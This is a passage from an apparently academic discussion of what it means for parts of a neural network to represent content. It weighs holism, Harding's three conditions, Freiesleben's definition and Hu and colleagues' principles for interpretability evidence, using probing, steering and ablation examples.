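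The fact that a sparse autoencoder's features can rebuild activations doesn't show that the features are parts of meanings. If the activations for "king" are a sum of features for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", that seems to support a rival account, in which the word's meaning comes from those parts and not from its neighbours. But someone could print words on sheets of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips and reuse some of the strips to make other words, and the strips would not be parts of what the words mean.

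The features also don't look like basic parts of meanings. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature in one small dictionary was for forms of "grow". The next strongest were for words that come before "me" or "myself", words ending in "-ing", and verbs about the body. The "grow" feature alone covers most of the word's meaning. The paper therefore treats features as further items in the network of similar meanings, alongside words.

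This requires features to be separate items that can be counted, although there are infinitely many directions between any two. The paper replies that nobody would expect a third meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. This seems right for salt, but not for a model that stores the time of year on a circle, where the direction halfway between those for New Year and late February represents late January. The paper accepts that some meanings, such as the meaning of "tall", are continuous, and a holist could perhaps count the whole circle as one item.

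Holism also doesn't settle whether the unit's response to a fox is an error. If the unit's direction lay close to one for kittens, that would be some evidence that the unit represents "cat", but that closeness would also be compatible with "cat, or fox in poor light".

### Harding's three conditions

Researchers need to test claims about content even while philosophers disagree about what determines it. Harding therefore devised experiments that supporters of different theories could adopt. The experiments test whether a feature carries information about something, whether the network uses that information, and whether the feature can misrepresent.

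A successful probe meets the first condition. To test for use, the researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property. For example, if a probe's probabilities for "singular" and "plural" change from 90% and 10% to 50% each, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Because nobody knows exactly how later layers use the information, the change should make every plausible probe for the property less certain. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before.

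The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If both become equally likely, that is evidence that the model was using information about number, but a switch to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% is not.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activations towards the correct answer and checks whether the output improves. If BERT rejected the sentence about dancing waltzes because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, changing that representation to "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

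Harding assumes the researcher has specified a task and a way to score the outputs. Someone who thinks history determines content can use the task the network was trained for, while a follower of Egan can choose whichever task they want to explain. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general, and so less useful in explanations.

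The conditions also don't specify which other properties to control for. Harding suggests testing correlated properties on examples where one is present without the other, but there are no such examples for "cat" and "undetached cat parts". Any edit that lowers probes' confidence about one also lowers their confidence about the other, so no intervention meets the requirement to leave the second unchanged.

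### Freiesleben's definition

Freiesleben (2023) proposes a simpler definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Part of a network represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve the same sums once that part is removed. Freiesleben uses "represents" as it applies to scientific models, as when *m* represents mass in Newton's laws, not as it applies to minds.

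Freiesleben used the definition to challenge claims about single units. One well-known method matches units with concepts by comparing the area of a picture where a unit is active with the area people have labelled as the concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover. If each area has ten squares and they share five, the score is 5/15, or 33%. The best examples in the original study scored about 30%, and a score of 4% was enough to count as a match. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In a later study, removing a unit typically reduced accuracy on a class by about 8%.

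Freiesleben concluded that networks probably don't store human concepts in single units, but might store them across many. Cammarata's 2026 results on newer network designs weaken the conclusion about single units but don't affect the definition. Ronge and colleagues also used the definition as a working test for dictionary features in their study of "coffee" and "coffins".

The definition allows one unit to represent several things. If the neuron activates for both cat faces and cars, and removing it makes the network worse at recognising each, it represents both cats and cars. This fits the view that a state can have several contents, but not Hacohen and Vishne's claim that representing one thing excludes representing another. The definition also has no condition for error. The unit that fires at foxes could represent both "cat" and "cat, or fox in poor light", and the definition would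 not determine whether its response to a fox was wrong.

### A logic of inference

In the newest proposal, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out five principles for how much researchers may conclude from each kind of evidence. They add that the choice of measurement affects every conclusion.

- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
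- Distinguish information that a probe can find from information that the network uses.
- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Check which results hold across different conditions and networks, then reconsider the choice of unit.

The third principle applies most directly to steering and ablation. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but the bird recovers its song if the region is permanently damaged. The immediate effect therefore partly reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain. Language models can have the opposite problem, because later components sometimes compensate for a removed attention head and make it look less important than it was.

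Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part of the network is supposed to do, then predicting what should change and what should stay the same. Suppose a researcher steers against the feature that fires on "coffee" and "coffins". If its role is to promote words beginning with "coff", both words should become less likely, but "espresso" should not. If its role is to make the model write about coffee, "coffee" and "espresso" should become less likely, but "coffins" should not.

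These principles don't depend on any theory of content. Hu and colleagues use "represented" for any information that someone can decode, which is close to the minimal notion on which a representation can't be mistaken. Egan could accept all five principles, since they concern computations, causes and correlations. Someone who believes in original content could accept them too, but would need a further rule to decide which of a unit's firings are mistakes.
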